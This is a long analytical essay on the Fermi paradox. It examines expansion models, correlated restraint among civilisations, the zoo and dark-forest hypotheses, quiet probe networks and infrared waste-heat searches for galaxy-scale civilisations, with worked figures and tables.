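*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to the whole universe. The model's three parameters are the rate at which galaxies produce expanders, the speed at which expanders spread, and the earliest date at which any could start. In the model, a galaxy produces no more observers like us once expanders reach it. Unlike the grabby aliens model, Kipping's model does not rely on hard steps.

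The share of galaxies that expanders have filled is

f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of separate expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now. Half the universe is full when X = ln 2, or about 0.69. If space itself were not expanding, X would be approximately

X = (π/3) · n · λ · u³ · T⁴.

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the rate at which each galaxy produces expanders, u is their speed and T is the time since the earliest possible start. T is raised to the fourth power because the volume each expander fills grows with the cube of its age, and the number of expanders also grows with time. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of space, which slows the spread.

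He uses two starting dates. The later one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for technology to develop, as it did on Earth. For the earlier one, he assumes that some rocky planets formed much sooner.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Expanders that would fill half the universe by now |
|---|---|---|
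| 0.1 of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1 of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

An expander that travels ten times as fast can fill about a thousand times the volume, which explains the difference between the last two rows. Going from half full to 99.9 per cent full takes only ten times as many expanders, because X has to rise from 0.69 to 6.9.

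These figures make the requirement for unanimity much stricter. If every galaxy produced 100,000 civilisations, a million galaxies would produce 100 billion. If just one of those expanded between galaxies at a tenth of light speed, it would be enough to fill half the universe. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares this to what David Brin called the exclusion principle in 1983, that an explanation for the silence has to rule out every such civilisation.

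The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that expanders never stall or lose interest, and it leaves out probes that pass through a galaxy without disturbing its living planets. A more awkward problem is that people could only find themselves in a region that expanders had not filled, however full the rest of the universe was. Our existence alone is therefore weak evidence that expanders are rare. Kipping considers a rule called the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. If civilisations and expanders become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant, which peaks when expanders have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is sound, but if it is, restraint has probably failed many times elsewhere.

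### Shared pressures

All the limits on p depend on the assumption that civilisations decide independently. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* rejects that assumption. Vallstrom suggests that shared features, such as pressure to cooperate, might lead old societies and super-AIs to all behave alike, in which case their choices would be correlated.

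A simple mixture shows how much this matters. Let s be the probability that some shared cause restrains every civilisation. If there is no such cause, each expands independently with probability p. The chance of no expander is now

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^N.

Suppose s is 50 per cent, p is 1 per cent and N is 100,000. The average civilisation then has a 0.5 per cent chance of expanding. If the civilisations were independent, an empty galaxy would be almost impossible, but with the shared cause its probability is 50 per cent. Correlation is therefore a valid answer to Hart, and the number of civilisations alone does not refute it.

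But the equation assumes that the shared cause stops every civilisation from expanding. A law of physics could do that. One reader of Centauri Dreams points out that nobody knows whether a probe can survive interstellar travel and keep copying itself without deteriorating, and if none can, no civilisation will be an exception. A shared preference is less likely to stop them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent probability that a shared pressure exists, but each civilisation under it still has a small chance of expanding.

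| Each civilisation's chance of expanding despite the pressure | Chance that none of 100,000 expands |
|---|---|
| Zero | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% |

A pressure that restrained 9,999 of every 10,000 civilisations would be extraordinarily strong by the standards of biology or history, but in a galaxy of about 100,000 civilisations it would still leave about ten that expand.

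Vallstrom also appeals to the principle of mediocrity, which he takes to mean that things are more likely to be "normal" or Gaussian than unique. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because the principle describes typical civilisations, and whether anyone expands depends on the civilisation most inclined to do so. If the urge to expand follows a bell curve across 100,000 civilisations, there is an even chance that none expands only if the threshold for expanding is more than 4.3 standard deviations above the average.

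### Whether selection makes behaviour uniform

Selection can make a behaviour nearly universal. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they supported larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, until nearly everyone lived in farming societies. Few people would have chosen this, since early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease.

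The example does little to support Vallstrom's argument, because the behaviour that became nearly universal was the one that captured territory. Farming could also cover the world while a few bands of foragers remained, but restraint would have to be universal to keep the galaxy empty, because even a few expanding civilisations could fill it.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a defence of space settlement, makes a similar argument about machines. It compares an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible with one that wants to make as many spaceships. If both started with the same resources, the spaceship-builder would win any realistic conflict and leave more successors. Selection would thus make machines' goals less varied, but it would favour goals that help them spread.

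Carl Sagan and William Newman tried to show that selection could work the other way. In a paper quoted by Centauri Dreams (2017), they imagine a society whose members can live almost indefinitely. Interstellar flight would be more dangerous than staying home, so those who cared less about long life would tend to die out. The society would end up with "a profound commitment to stasis even on rather long cosmic time scales".

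Sagan and Newman's argument assumes, as they say themselves, that the two types start out reproducing at the same rate. But a settler who takes a 50 per cent risk of death and founds a colony of a thousand has far more successors than someone who stays safely at home. The survivors would also live around other stars, where selection in the home society could not remove their descendants. Sagan and Newman also argue that aggressive societies destroy themselves, but that would still leave peaceful ones free to settle empty systems.

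The rule Vallstrom cites from life history theory also predicts different behaviour in a crowded home system than next to an empty one. Selection would remove expanders everywhere only if expansion harmed the expanders themselves or if others punished them for it.

### Control within one civilisation

Restraint could hold even if some members of a civilisation reject it, provided their government can stop them from leaving. Hanson's frontier model assumes that such control fails, but he has also explained why rulers might attempt it. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects a future world government to regulate economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could ignore those regulations, out-compete industries at home and lower the central rulers' standing.

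Banning colonies would be simpler than governing them. Decisions would take years to reach distant colonies, and the colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing it down. One colony that escaped control and kept expanding would undo every success in restraining the others, and this risk would grow with the number of colonies. A ban would leave the civilisation weak if it ever met an expanding one, but rulers might not worry much about a meeting a billion years away.

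This gives Vallstrom's theory a mechanism it otherwise lacks. Rulers in unrelated civilisations could all want to keep control, whatever else they valued, even if they were neither cooperative nor satisfied with what they had. They would also enforce the rule where enforcement is easiest, within a single planetary system that light crosses in hours.

In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson describes a stable, restrictive world government as probably the largest remaining barrier to humanity reaching the stars. He thinks only an extremely severe catastrophe could prevent civilisation from recovering in the roughly half a billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. But a world government might become permanent, because once innovation had run out, it would not have to adapt to anything new and could concentrate on keeping power.

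One of his readers objected, however, that half a billion years is a long time to keep power. If such a government had a 1 per cent chance in each million years of losing control for long enough to let an expedition escape, it would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 million years without an escape. To have an even chance, it would have to fail less than once every 720 million years on average. For an even chance that 100,000 such governments all prevented escapes for that long, each would have to fail less than once every 72 trillion years on average.

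Superintelligence might make government far more durable than any human example suggests. Assadi notes that an advanced AI would have no natural lifespan, could correct errors in its stored values, and could return to an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted. A civilisation that gave such a system control before any settlers left could keep the same policy for a very long time. That policy could equally be expansion, so durable government leads to universal restraint only if every civilisation bans expansion before it sends out its first settlers.

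Assadi writes that strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence, could also stop competition from determining the future. An advantage for defence would protect civilisations that stayed at home, but it would not keep others from taking the rest of the galaxy.

### Whether colonisation breeds conflict

A government might also ban colonies out of fear. Torres, who writes about risks to human survival, argued in a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus that settling space could make extinction more likely. In Torres's view, colonists on different worlds would evolve, modify their bodies and minds, and develop separate ideologies until they could barely understand each other. Mutual suspicion would create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence, the other takes this as preparation for an attack, and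 even peaceful neighbours drift towards war.

On Earth, governments and deterrence help contain this problem. Torres doubts that either would work between stars. A ship at a quarter of light speed would take about 82 years to reach Gliese 581, a star some 20 light-years away, far too long for a police force to respond. Deterrence requires a victim to know who attacked and to survive long enough to strike back. With billions of species and very powerful weapons, neither would be certain, so a frightened civilisation might attack first.

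If Torres is right, every civilisation has a similar reason to stay at home, because the slowness of travel and messages does not depend on biology or culture. Their restraint could therefore be correlated. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that with enough independent settlements, one would almost inevitably create something capable of destroying the galaxy, unless government were effective nearly everywhere.

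*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* is a published reply to a longer version of Torres's argument. It makes several objections.

- **Weapons.** Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would last tens of millions of years.
- **Defence.** An attacker would face enormous delays and supply problems, while defenders could concentrate their forces and destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to take.
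- **Motives.** Aggression and the desire for territory came from biological evolution, and minds that no longer evolved biologically should lose them.
- **Diversity at home.** Advanced minds would also diverge if they stayed on Earth, where they could attack each other much more easily. Preventing that would require severe repression.

The objection about motives is the least convincing, since selection can act on machines too. The objection about defence is better, and it also weakens the case for a ban, because colonies that are hard to conquer have less to fear from each other. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford answers the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres. Crawford accepts that conflict in space is a serious danger but thinks federal institutions could reduce it, beginning with a stronger United Nations or a world space agency. Such institutions could work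 more easily between planets than between stars.

Torres's argument also assumes that no other civilisation can colonise space. If others exist, staying at home leaves the galaxy to them. According to the reply, some might accept their own version of Torres's reasoning, but nothing guarantees that they all would. Fear of conflict gives every civilisation a reason to stay at home, but it might also lead some to expand to keep dangerous rivals from growing.

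### Galactic clubs and cliques

Restraint might be more likely to hold if civilisations agreed on a rule and enforced it together. Astronomers have studied this possibility mainly as part of the zoo hypothesis, the idea that extraterrestrials have agreed to leave Earth alone. An agreement not to expand would face the same problem of getting everyone to join.

One proposal is that the galaxy's first civilisation passed its values to the second, which passed them to the third, and so on. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether light is fast enough for this. If two civilisations arise t years apart at a distance of d light-years, the earlier one can reach the later one before it develops its own outlook only if

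t > d.

Two civilisations on opposite sides of the galaxy, for example, might be 50,000 light-years apart. If the second arose 20,000 years after the first, it would make its own decisions for 30,000 years before hearing from it. Forgan placed civilisations at random in a ring around the galactic centre and found that the chain broke repeatedly. In a more realistic simulation with few civilisations, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs, even though the gaps between arrivals could reach about 300 million years.

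Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, then counted the groups that civilisations would form. The first civilisation led a group of all those its signals could reach in time, and those it could not reach started their own groups. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and arose within a few million years of each other, a thousand of them still formed about three groups. When they arose further apart in time, most were alone unless there were more than 300. A single group formed only if civilisations lasted much longer than a million years and arose close together in time. Forgan considers this unlikely, and he found that one very old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest.

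Light delay should be less of a problem for superintelligences that last for billions of years. Suppose one has been broadcasting a rule of restraint since the beginning, and 100,000 other civilisations arise at random over the next five billion years. Its signals cross the galaxy in at most 100,000 years, so on average no more than two of the others would arise before the signals reached them. But those two could be enough to settle the galaxy, and the other 99,998 might hear the rule and not follow it. Forgan notes that norms among independent civilisations need policing, that groups can change their minds, and that a single galactic culture would probably have to be imposed by political or military means.

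The information-sharing cliques that Vallstrom proposes would not do this policing. In graph theory, a clique is a group in which every member has a direct link to every other. A clique of 100,000 civilisations would need about five billion links, and messages on some of them would take tens of thousands of years to arrive. A civilisation that wanted territory could also leave the clique or never join it.

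The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more ambitious form of agreement. He suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" of the most powerful minds in existence, whose preferences or agreements amount to norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. Such norms could avoid the problem of light delay if new minds could work out what the host would want without waiting for a message. A weak newcomer might follow them in case a stronger mind was watching.

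This could produce correlated behaviour among minds that had never met, but the norm would not necessarily be restraint. Powerful minds might prefer orderly expansion with agreed borders, which would waste less than a race and still fill the galaxy. Some newcomers would draw the wrong conclusion, doubt that the host existed, or not care what it wanted. To stop them, the host would need to be able to act where they lived.

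### Probes that hunt probes

Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. Hunters could also arise by accident. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a large copying error might produce probes that no longer recognised the originals as their own kind and consumed them for materials.

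Biologists describe predators and prey with the Lotka–Volterra equations. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators,

growth of prey = ax − bxy
growth of predators = gxy − my.

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply, b is the rate at which each predator catches them, g is the rate at which predators multiply by eating prey, and m is the rate at which predators die. Predator numbers hold steady when the number of prey, x, equals m/g, which is greater than zero. If prey become scarcer than that, predators starve and the prey recover. Predators that depend on their prey therefore tend to limit it without eliminating it.

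In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), Forgan applied such equations to probes moving between stars. Many of the stable outcomes left relatively large numbers of prey in the galaxy, sometimes more prey than predators. The 2022 paper corrects some of his assumptions but also concludes that predators cannot resolve the Fermi paradox.

Hunters that ran on starlight could survive without prey, but they would still have to catch the probes. Wiley points out that the original probes travel outwards at the highest speed available and stop only to copy themselves. Hunters that start later with the same engines never reach the frontier, just as Hanson's pursuing fleets never catch rebels in equally fast ships. Hunters that stopped less often to copy themselves could catch up in one direction, but there would be too few to do so in every direction.

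Hunters could succeed if they were already waiting when the probes set out. Suppose a new civilisation launches its first self-replicating probe 500 years after its first radio signals, and an enforcer's station sends a ship at a tenth of light speed as soon as it detects those signals. The signals take d years to reach a station d light-years away, and the ship then takes 10d years to reach the civilisation. It arrives within the 500 years only if the station is no more than about 45 light-years away.

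A galactic disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick would need at least 20 million such stations, or one for every 5,000 stars. Ships travelling close to light speed would reduce the number to about 120,000. The stations would also have to follow the same orders for billions of years without any of them becoming an expander itself.

Wright and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. If the machines never improved, civilisations on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to develop better technology before the machines reached them. If the machines did improve, they would amount to an intelligent civilisation spanning the galaxy. Any power that could enforce restraint everywhere would likewise have to expand across the galaxy first, and its machines would have to have escaped our notice.

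## Reasons to stay quiet or hide

A superintelligence might go unseen because it has no interest in humans, has decided to leave us alone, fears being found, or expands in a way that leaves few traces. These explanations make different assumptions about who else is in the galaxy, and some contradict each other.

### Indifference

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom writes that old societies and super-AIs ought to get "more or less no benefit" from contacting us. This is plausible as far as trade goes, since a mind a billion years older than humanity would probably learn little from human science and could find raw materials closer to home.

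Cooperative minds might still contact us to help, but Vallstrom expects them to respond to requests rather than intervene everywhere. He suggests that we probably wouldn't blame such minds for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals. This is convincing for minds that live far away, but less so for a machine already in the solar system, which might have been able to deflect the dinosaurs' asteroid with little effort.

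Humanity has made little effort to ask other civilisations for help. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a listener with a square kilometre of radio antennas could detect a television station's carrier wave from about 50 light-years away. The same listener could detect the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico from 200,000 light-years away, but only in a narrow beam and for about 2 per cent of the time. Most deliberate messages have been brief and much weaker than military or astronomical radar.

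About 1,250 star systems lie within 50 light-years. If one star in a million had a superintelligence, the chance of finding one there would be about 1 in 800. The lack of a reply is therefore weak evidence about how helpful such minds are.

A superintelligence with no wish to talk to us might still want to study a planet where life had evolved independently, and it could do so without revealing itself.

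### The zoo hypothesis

John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) gives a version in which one or more civilisations know about us and could reach us, but have decided not to disturb us or reveal that they exist.

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, defends a conclusion he reached with Dirk Schulze-Makuch in 2024, that the choice may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". Under the zoo hypothesis, someone has protected the Earth. "Nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare or absent throughout the galaxy's history. Crawford gives the most favourable value to every factor in the Drake equation except lifetime. About one civilisation would then arise each year, and roughly ten billion would have arisen so far, one for every ten stars. Even if each lasted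 only 1,000 years, some would have had ample opportunity to come here. Yet he argues that nobody has ever taken over the Earth, since otherwise our own evolutionary history would not be intact.

This argument by elimination omits restraint, the possibility that civilisations never expanded and so left the Earth alone without protecting it. But both restraint and the zoo hypothesis would fail if there were a single exception, and Crawford sees no reason why many civilisations would all keep the same rules.

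A zoo run by a single civilisation would not require agreement between civilisations. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) points out that if one civilisation's probes reached this region first, Earth could lie entirely within its zone of control. That civilisation would only have to guard living planets, which is easier than preventing expansion everywhere. But it would need to have expanded this far, kept rivals out and held to the same policy for as long as Earth had life worth protecting. The zoo would then be a product of successful expansion, which Vallstrom's theory rules out.

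*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides zoo hypotheses into testable and untestable ones, and counts any deliberate concealment by an advanced civilisation as untestable. Crawford thinks even careful zookeepers might leave evidence. Space industry produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Zookeepers might be unable to stop those specks from drifting into the solar system. Living planets would also be hard to hide. If astronomers found many rich biospheres but no technology, hidden civilisations would be one explanation, although intelligence might just be rare.

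Humans could also try to prompt a reply by sending a message. Vidal and colleagues describe an argument by Douglas Vakoch that watchers may be waiting for us to make the first explicit contact. A probe in the solar system could reply within hours or days. But watchers determined to stay hidden would ignore the message, so silence would be evidence only against the presence of watchers willing to reply.

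### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* compares civilisations to armed hunters in a wood at night who keep silent and shoot anyone they find. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, sets out two premises behind the idea: civilisations cannot be certain of one another's intentions, and any of them might suddenly leap ahead in technology. A weak neighbour may therefore become deadly. Naudé applies the argument to superintelligences because he expects any advanced civilisation we meet to be artificial.

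A civilisation deciding whether to reveal itself has to compare two possibilities. Let f be the probability of friendly contact and G the gain from it. Let h be the probability that a hostile listener destroys the civilisation and L the loss if that happens. If hiding is perfectly safe, revealing itself pays only if

fG > hL.

Suppose the civilisation values its future at 100 units and friendly contact would add 5. Each listener within range independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a hunter, and a single hunter is enough to destroy the civilisation. If there are no hunters, contact adds 5 units in total, however many listeners there are.

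| Listeners | Chance of at least one hunter | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.80 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.52 | 9.56 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.83 | 63.4 |

The civilisation should reveal itself if there are four listeners but hide if there are five. Extra listeners add danger but no benefit, so the case for hiding grows stronger as the number of civilisations in the galaxy increases. By the same calculation, superintelligences have little reason to hide if the galaxy contains few of them.

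In the game that Naudé presents, a friendly reply is worth zero to the broadcaster and destruction is worth −1. Broadcasting can therefore never be better than staying quiet, so most of the game's conclusion is built into its payoffs.

*Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016), a blog post with a simple economic model, allows for a real gain. Two species that meet peacefully divide their combined resources in proportion to their technology, but a much more advanced species may destroy the other. If its message is sure to be heard, a species should broadcast only if the probability of destruction is no higher than

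(value of peaceful contact − value of hiding) ÷ (value of peaceful contact − value of destruction).

Diminishing returns lower this limit. Suppose peaceful contact would raise a civilisation's resources from one star to two, and destruction would leave it with none.

| Benefit from x stars | Highest acceptable chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| x | 50% |
| √x | 29% |
| x/(x + 1) | 25% |
| ln x | 0% |

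The last figure is zero because the logarithm falls without limit as x approaches zero, so no finite gain can make up for even a slight risk of annihilation. Logarithmic returns were a poor reason for a civilisation to stay small, but they are a much better reason for it to stay quiet. However, in the model, a species that hides is never discovered. If hiding also carries some risk of annihilation, both choices look infinitely bad and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

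### Whether hunters would shoot

Hiding makes sense only if a listener might attack, and attacking is risky. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that even irrationally aggressive civilisations could probably be deterred. By the time a weapon arrived, the target might have become stronger than the attacker. Survivors might take revenge, and other civilisations might act against such a dangerous neighbour. Korhonen also cites simulations in which peaceful, cooperative civilisations tend to out-compete aggressive ones in the long run, which supports Vallstrom's first link.

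*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) describes a simulation of civilisations whose technology grew at different rates. ("Hobbesian trap" means attacking out of fear that the other side will attack first.) At each turn, one civilisation could attack another, do nothing, or hide, which made it look less advanced than it was. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked first when they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want later.

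But attacks and observations in this model happen instantly, and a stronger attacker always destroys its target completely. Two of Korhonen's main reasons for caution are that weapons arrive slowly and that some of the target may survive. The model excludes both, so it may describe neighbours on one planet better than those in space.

An attack can also expose the attacker. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, notes that when a conspicuous civilisation suddenly disappears, distant observers may infer that another one has taken its place. A cautious species might still attack a noisy neighbour to stop it drawing attention to the area. Kent thinks species can also stay hidden without intending to. If predators remove conspicuous species, the survivors will include many that never had the ability or initiative to advertise themselves. Selection could also produce quiet civilisations in this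 way, whether or not they are cooperative or satisfied.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) finds that ten of the sixteen treatments it examined of the decision to strike assume a known set of players. In space, no civilisation can be sure it has found all its neighbours. In Dam's example, a known enemy will attack in every period after the first. If nobody else is involved, a civilisation that strikes can expect to survive for 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

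An unseen third party could reverse that advantage by punishing the strike or helping a civilisation that held back. Dam proves that striking is certain to remain the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if it thinks the probability of a third party acting is 44.5 per cent or less. The limit falls to 3.9 per cent when the civilisation looks 200 periods beyond the first. These are worst-case limits, so a civilisation that thinks third-party intervention is unlikely might still have good reason to strike. The proof also applies to doing nothing, for which the limit is below one half too. It therefore undermines the claim that civilisations must always strike, but does not show that they should hold back.

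### The oxygen objection

Life on Earth was detectable from space long before anyone built a radio. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that oxygen built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago and changed the spectrum of the light that Earth reflects. Light could have crossed the galaxy 24,000 times since then, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed could have arrived from the far side within a million years. Any hunter that wanted to destroy possible rivals early had ample warning, yet life on Earth survived.

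*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) describes detection as an "opt-out" game, because living planets and technology are visible unless someone hides them. A civilisation that stops broadcasting today cannot hide the light that left its planet a billion years ago.

One could reply that hunters ignore microbes and wait for technology. Earth's radio signals are little more than a century old, so a hunter 1,000 light-years away has not received them yet. But waiting is dangerous if Naudé's second premise is true and young civilisations can advance very suddenly. Even with weapons that travelled at nearly the speed of light, that hunter could not strike until about 2,000 years after our first broadcasts, and by then we might have settled other stars. A hunter that feared sudden progress would do better to destroy living planets early, which has not happened here, or to station weapons near all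 of them. To station the weapons, it would first have to spread across the galaxy.

Fear might keep civilisations quiet even if there were no hunters. Kent considers a galaxy in which most or all species stay at home because each fears the others. But without hunters, nothing would remove a careless or brave species, and its signals or large structures would remain visible. The dark forest hypothesis therefore explains the silence only if hunters exist but have overlooked Earth, or if every species is always cautious.

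### Quiet expansion

Ivliev expects machines to spread without hiding and still be hard to see. The ten-kilogram probe he describes would need only 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy to travel at a hundredth of light speed. Ten times that speed would take a hundred times the energy, which a civilisation running on 10¹⁶ watts would use in less than half a second.

The probes Ivliev imagines would be quiet because most of what they do requires little power. They would hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and use small amounts of local material. They would choose targets for their scientific or practical value, and might observe planets with life from nearby airless bodies to avoid contaminating those planets.

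Even a very large network could be almost invisible from a distance. A billion sites running on a megawatt each would together give off 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat. That is about 50 times humanity's present energy use, but the galaxy shines with roughly 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

The network stays that small only if something limits copying. Ivliev starts with about 10,000 probes, each of which makes two or three more. If every probe in one generation produced two in the next, the seventeenth new generation would contain 1.3 billion. Another seven generations would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars. An order to shut down would take 10,000 years to reach a probe 10,000 light-years away, so the limit would depend on the local checks that Ivliev proposes. If one lineage lost its limit, the expansion might soon become visible.

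Ivliev's argument would help explain why no galaxy looks engineered, but he doesn't use it to claim that quiet probes are everywhere. He offers four possible reasons why we haven't found artefacts near us: no civilisation with self-extending industry in space arose close enough, such civilisations spread very thinly, their probes are here but undetected, or some universal constraint prevents even quiet expansion. He prefers the first because it requires no secrecy, coordination or restraint among independent civilisations.

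Vallstrom's figures make the second explanation more plausible than he allows. He expects between a million and a billion sites. If they were scattered at random among a hundred billion stars, the chance that the Sun had one would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The odds improve if probes prefer living worlds. He cites a simulation in which 0.3 per cent of the galaxy's stars, or about 300 million, have a suitable habitable planet. A billion probes could visit all of these stars, but a million could visit only one in 300. The absence of artefacts would therefore be strong evidence against an old, dense network that sought out life, but much weaker evidence against a sparse one. An inactive ten-kilogram object could also have been here for a billion years without anyone finding it.

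### Where the reasons conflict

The four reasons account for different absences.

| Reason | No messages to us | No visitors found here | No large works seen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Explains it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
| Zoo hypothesis | Explains it | Explains it if every visitor obeys | Explains it only if the zookeepers hide or avoid such works |
| Fear | Explains it | Explains it if expeditions would expose their senders | Explains it, because waste heat is conspicuous |
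| Quiet expansion | Explains it if probes rarely transmit | Explains it only if probes are sparse or hard to find | Explains it |

A civilisation that ignored us could still surround its stars with energy collectors, whose heat would reach our telescopes. It could also mine the asteroids in our solar system. Vallstrom can use indifference to explain why no civilisation contacts us, but he still needs diminishing returns to explain the absence of construction on a galactic scale.

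Hiding out of fear fits badly with the rest of his theory. The dark forest hypothesis assumes that there are dangerous rivals, or at least a widespread belief in them, whereas he expects old minds to be cooperative. If they are, and can recognise this in one another, they have little reason to hide. If they cannot recognise it, his cliques of societies that share information would be hard to form, because every member would first have to reveal itself to strangers.

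The zoo hypothesis assumes that civilizations agree to leave Earth alone or that a single ruler makes them do so, and either would make hunters unlikely. A power able to keep every visitor away from Earth for billions of years could presumably also stop an attack on it. Hunters would not respect a rule that protected future rivals. Such a power and hunters could exist in different parts of the galaxy, but they could not both control the region around the Sun.

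Quiet expansion fits better with non-interference than with fear. The small probes that Ivliev describes could watch a living planet without disturbing it, and a civilisation could send them for its own safety without wanting to talk to us. A frightened civilisation would have more reason not to send them, since each probe could lead a hunter back to its makers. These explanations also affect where we should search. Zookeepers would need some presence near the Sun, as would a civilisation whose probes sought out living worlds, but indifferent or frightened minds could be anywhere in the galaxy.

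## What searches have found and what silence supports

Astronomers have looked for other civilisations in distant galaxies and around single stars, and have searched for their radio signals. They have made the most progress by looking for waste heat, because a civilisation that uses a lot of energy has to give off heat, whatever its goals or beliefs.

### Why used energy leaves as heat

Energy does not disappear when a machine uses it. A computer that draws 100 watts warms its room with 100 watts. A civilisation that kept its heat would grow hotter until it radiated as much as it took in. It could store some energy, but only until the store was full. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* expresses this balance as

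α + ε = γ + ν,

where each term is a fraction of the available starlight. A civilisation takes in α as starlight and ε from other sources, such as fusion. It gives off γ as waste heat and ν in other forms, such as radio beams. If ε and ν are small, a civilisation that collects 10 per cent of a galaxy's starlight gives off that 10 per cent as infrared.

The colder an object is, the longer the wavelength at which it radiates most strongly. That wavelength in micrometres is about 2,900 divided by the object's temperature in kelvin. It is about 10 micrometres at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, and 97 micrometres at 30 K. NASA's WISE telescope, which mapped the whole sky in 2010, observed at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. It was therefore good at finding warm structures and poor at finding very cold ones.

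A civilisation could lower the temperature of its waste heat by building larger radiators. A sphere around the Sun would settle at 300 K if its radius were 1.7 times that of Earth's orbit. To reach 30 K it would need 100 times the radius and 10,000 times the area. A mind that mainly wanted to compute might think this worthwhile, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit would fall tenfold. *Slysh haloes* (2026) concludes that waste heat would stay fairly warm if the main constraint were building material, but much colder if it were the total energy available over cosmic time. Searches for the colder heat would need submillimetre telescopes, which observe wavelengths between infrared and radio. Infrared searches are therefore especially likely to miss the patient computing minds described in earlier sections.

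### Searches of whole galaxies

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues used WISE to survey about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search, and reported the results in the third part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They began with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point, removed faulty detections, crowded regions and objects with the colours of stars, and inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye. No galaxy turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty were bright enough in the mid-infrared to be turning more than 50 per cent of their starlight into it, including Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust.

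These limits are loose because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. The survey's colour filter also removed many elliptical galaxies. Some of these are among the best places to look, because they contain so little dust that waste heat equal to a few per cent of their starlight would stand out.

Radio observations can help show whether a galaxy's infrared light comes from dust or from the waste heat of machines. Galaxies that form stars quickly emit infrared and radio waves in a fairly steady proportion, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this relationship to check the reddest WISE galaxies and concluded that Type III civilisations are very rare or do not exist.

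Two searches in 2026 looked for much smaller amounts of heat. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set an upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 galaxies. The typical limit was between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, depending on the temperature of the heat. They concluded that no more than about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 turns 21 per cent or more of that starlight into heat at 300 K. This conclusion uses the standard rule that if none of N galaxies has a feature, the share of all galaxies that have it is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence.

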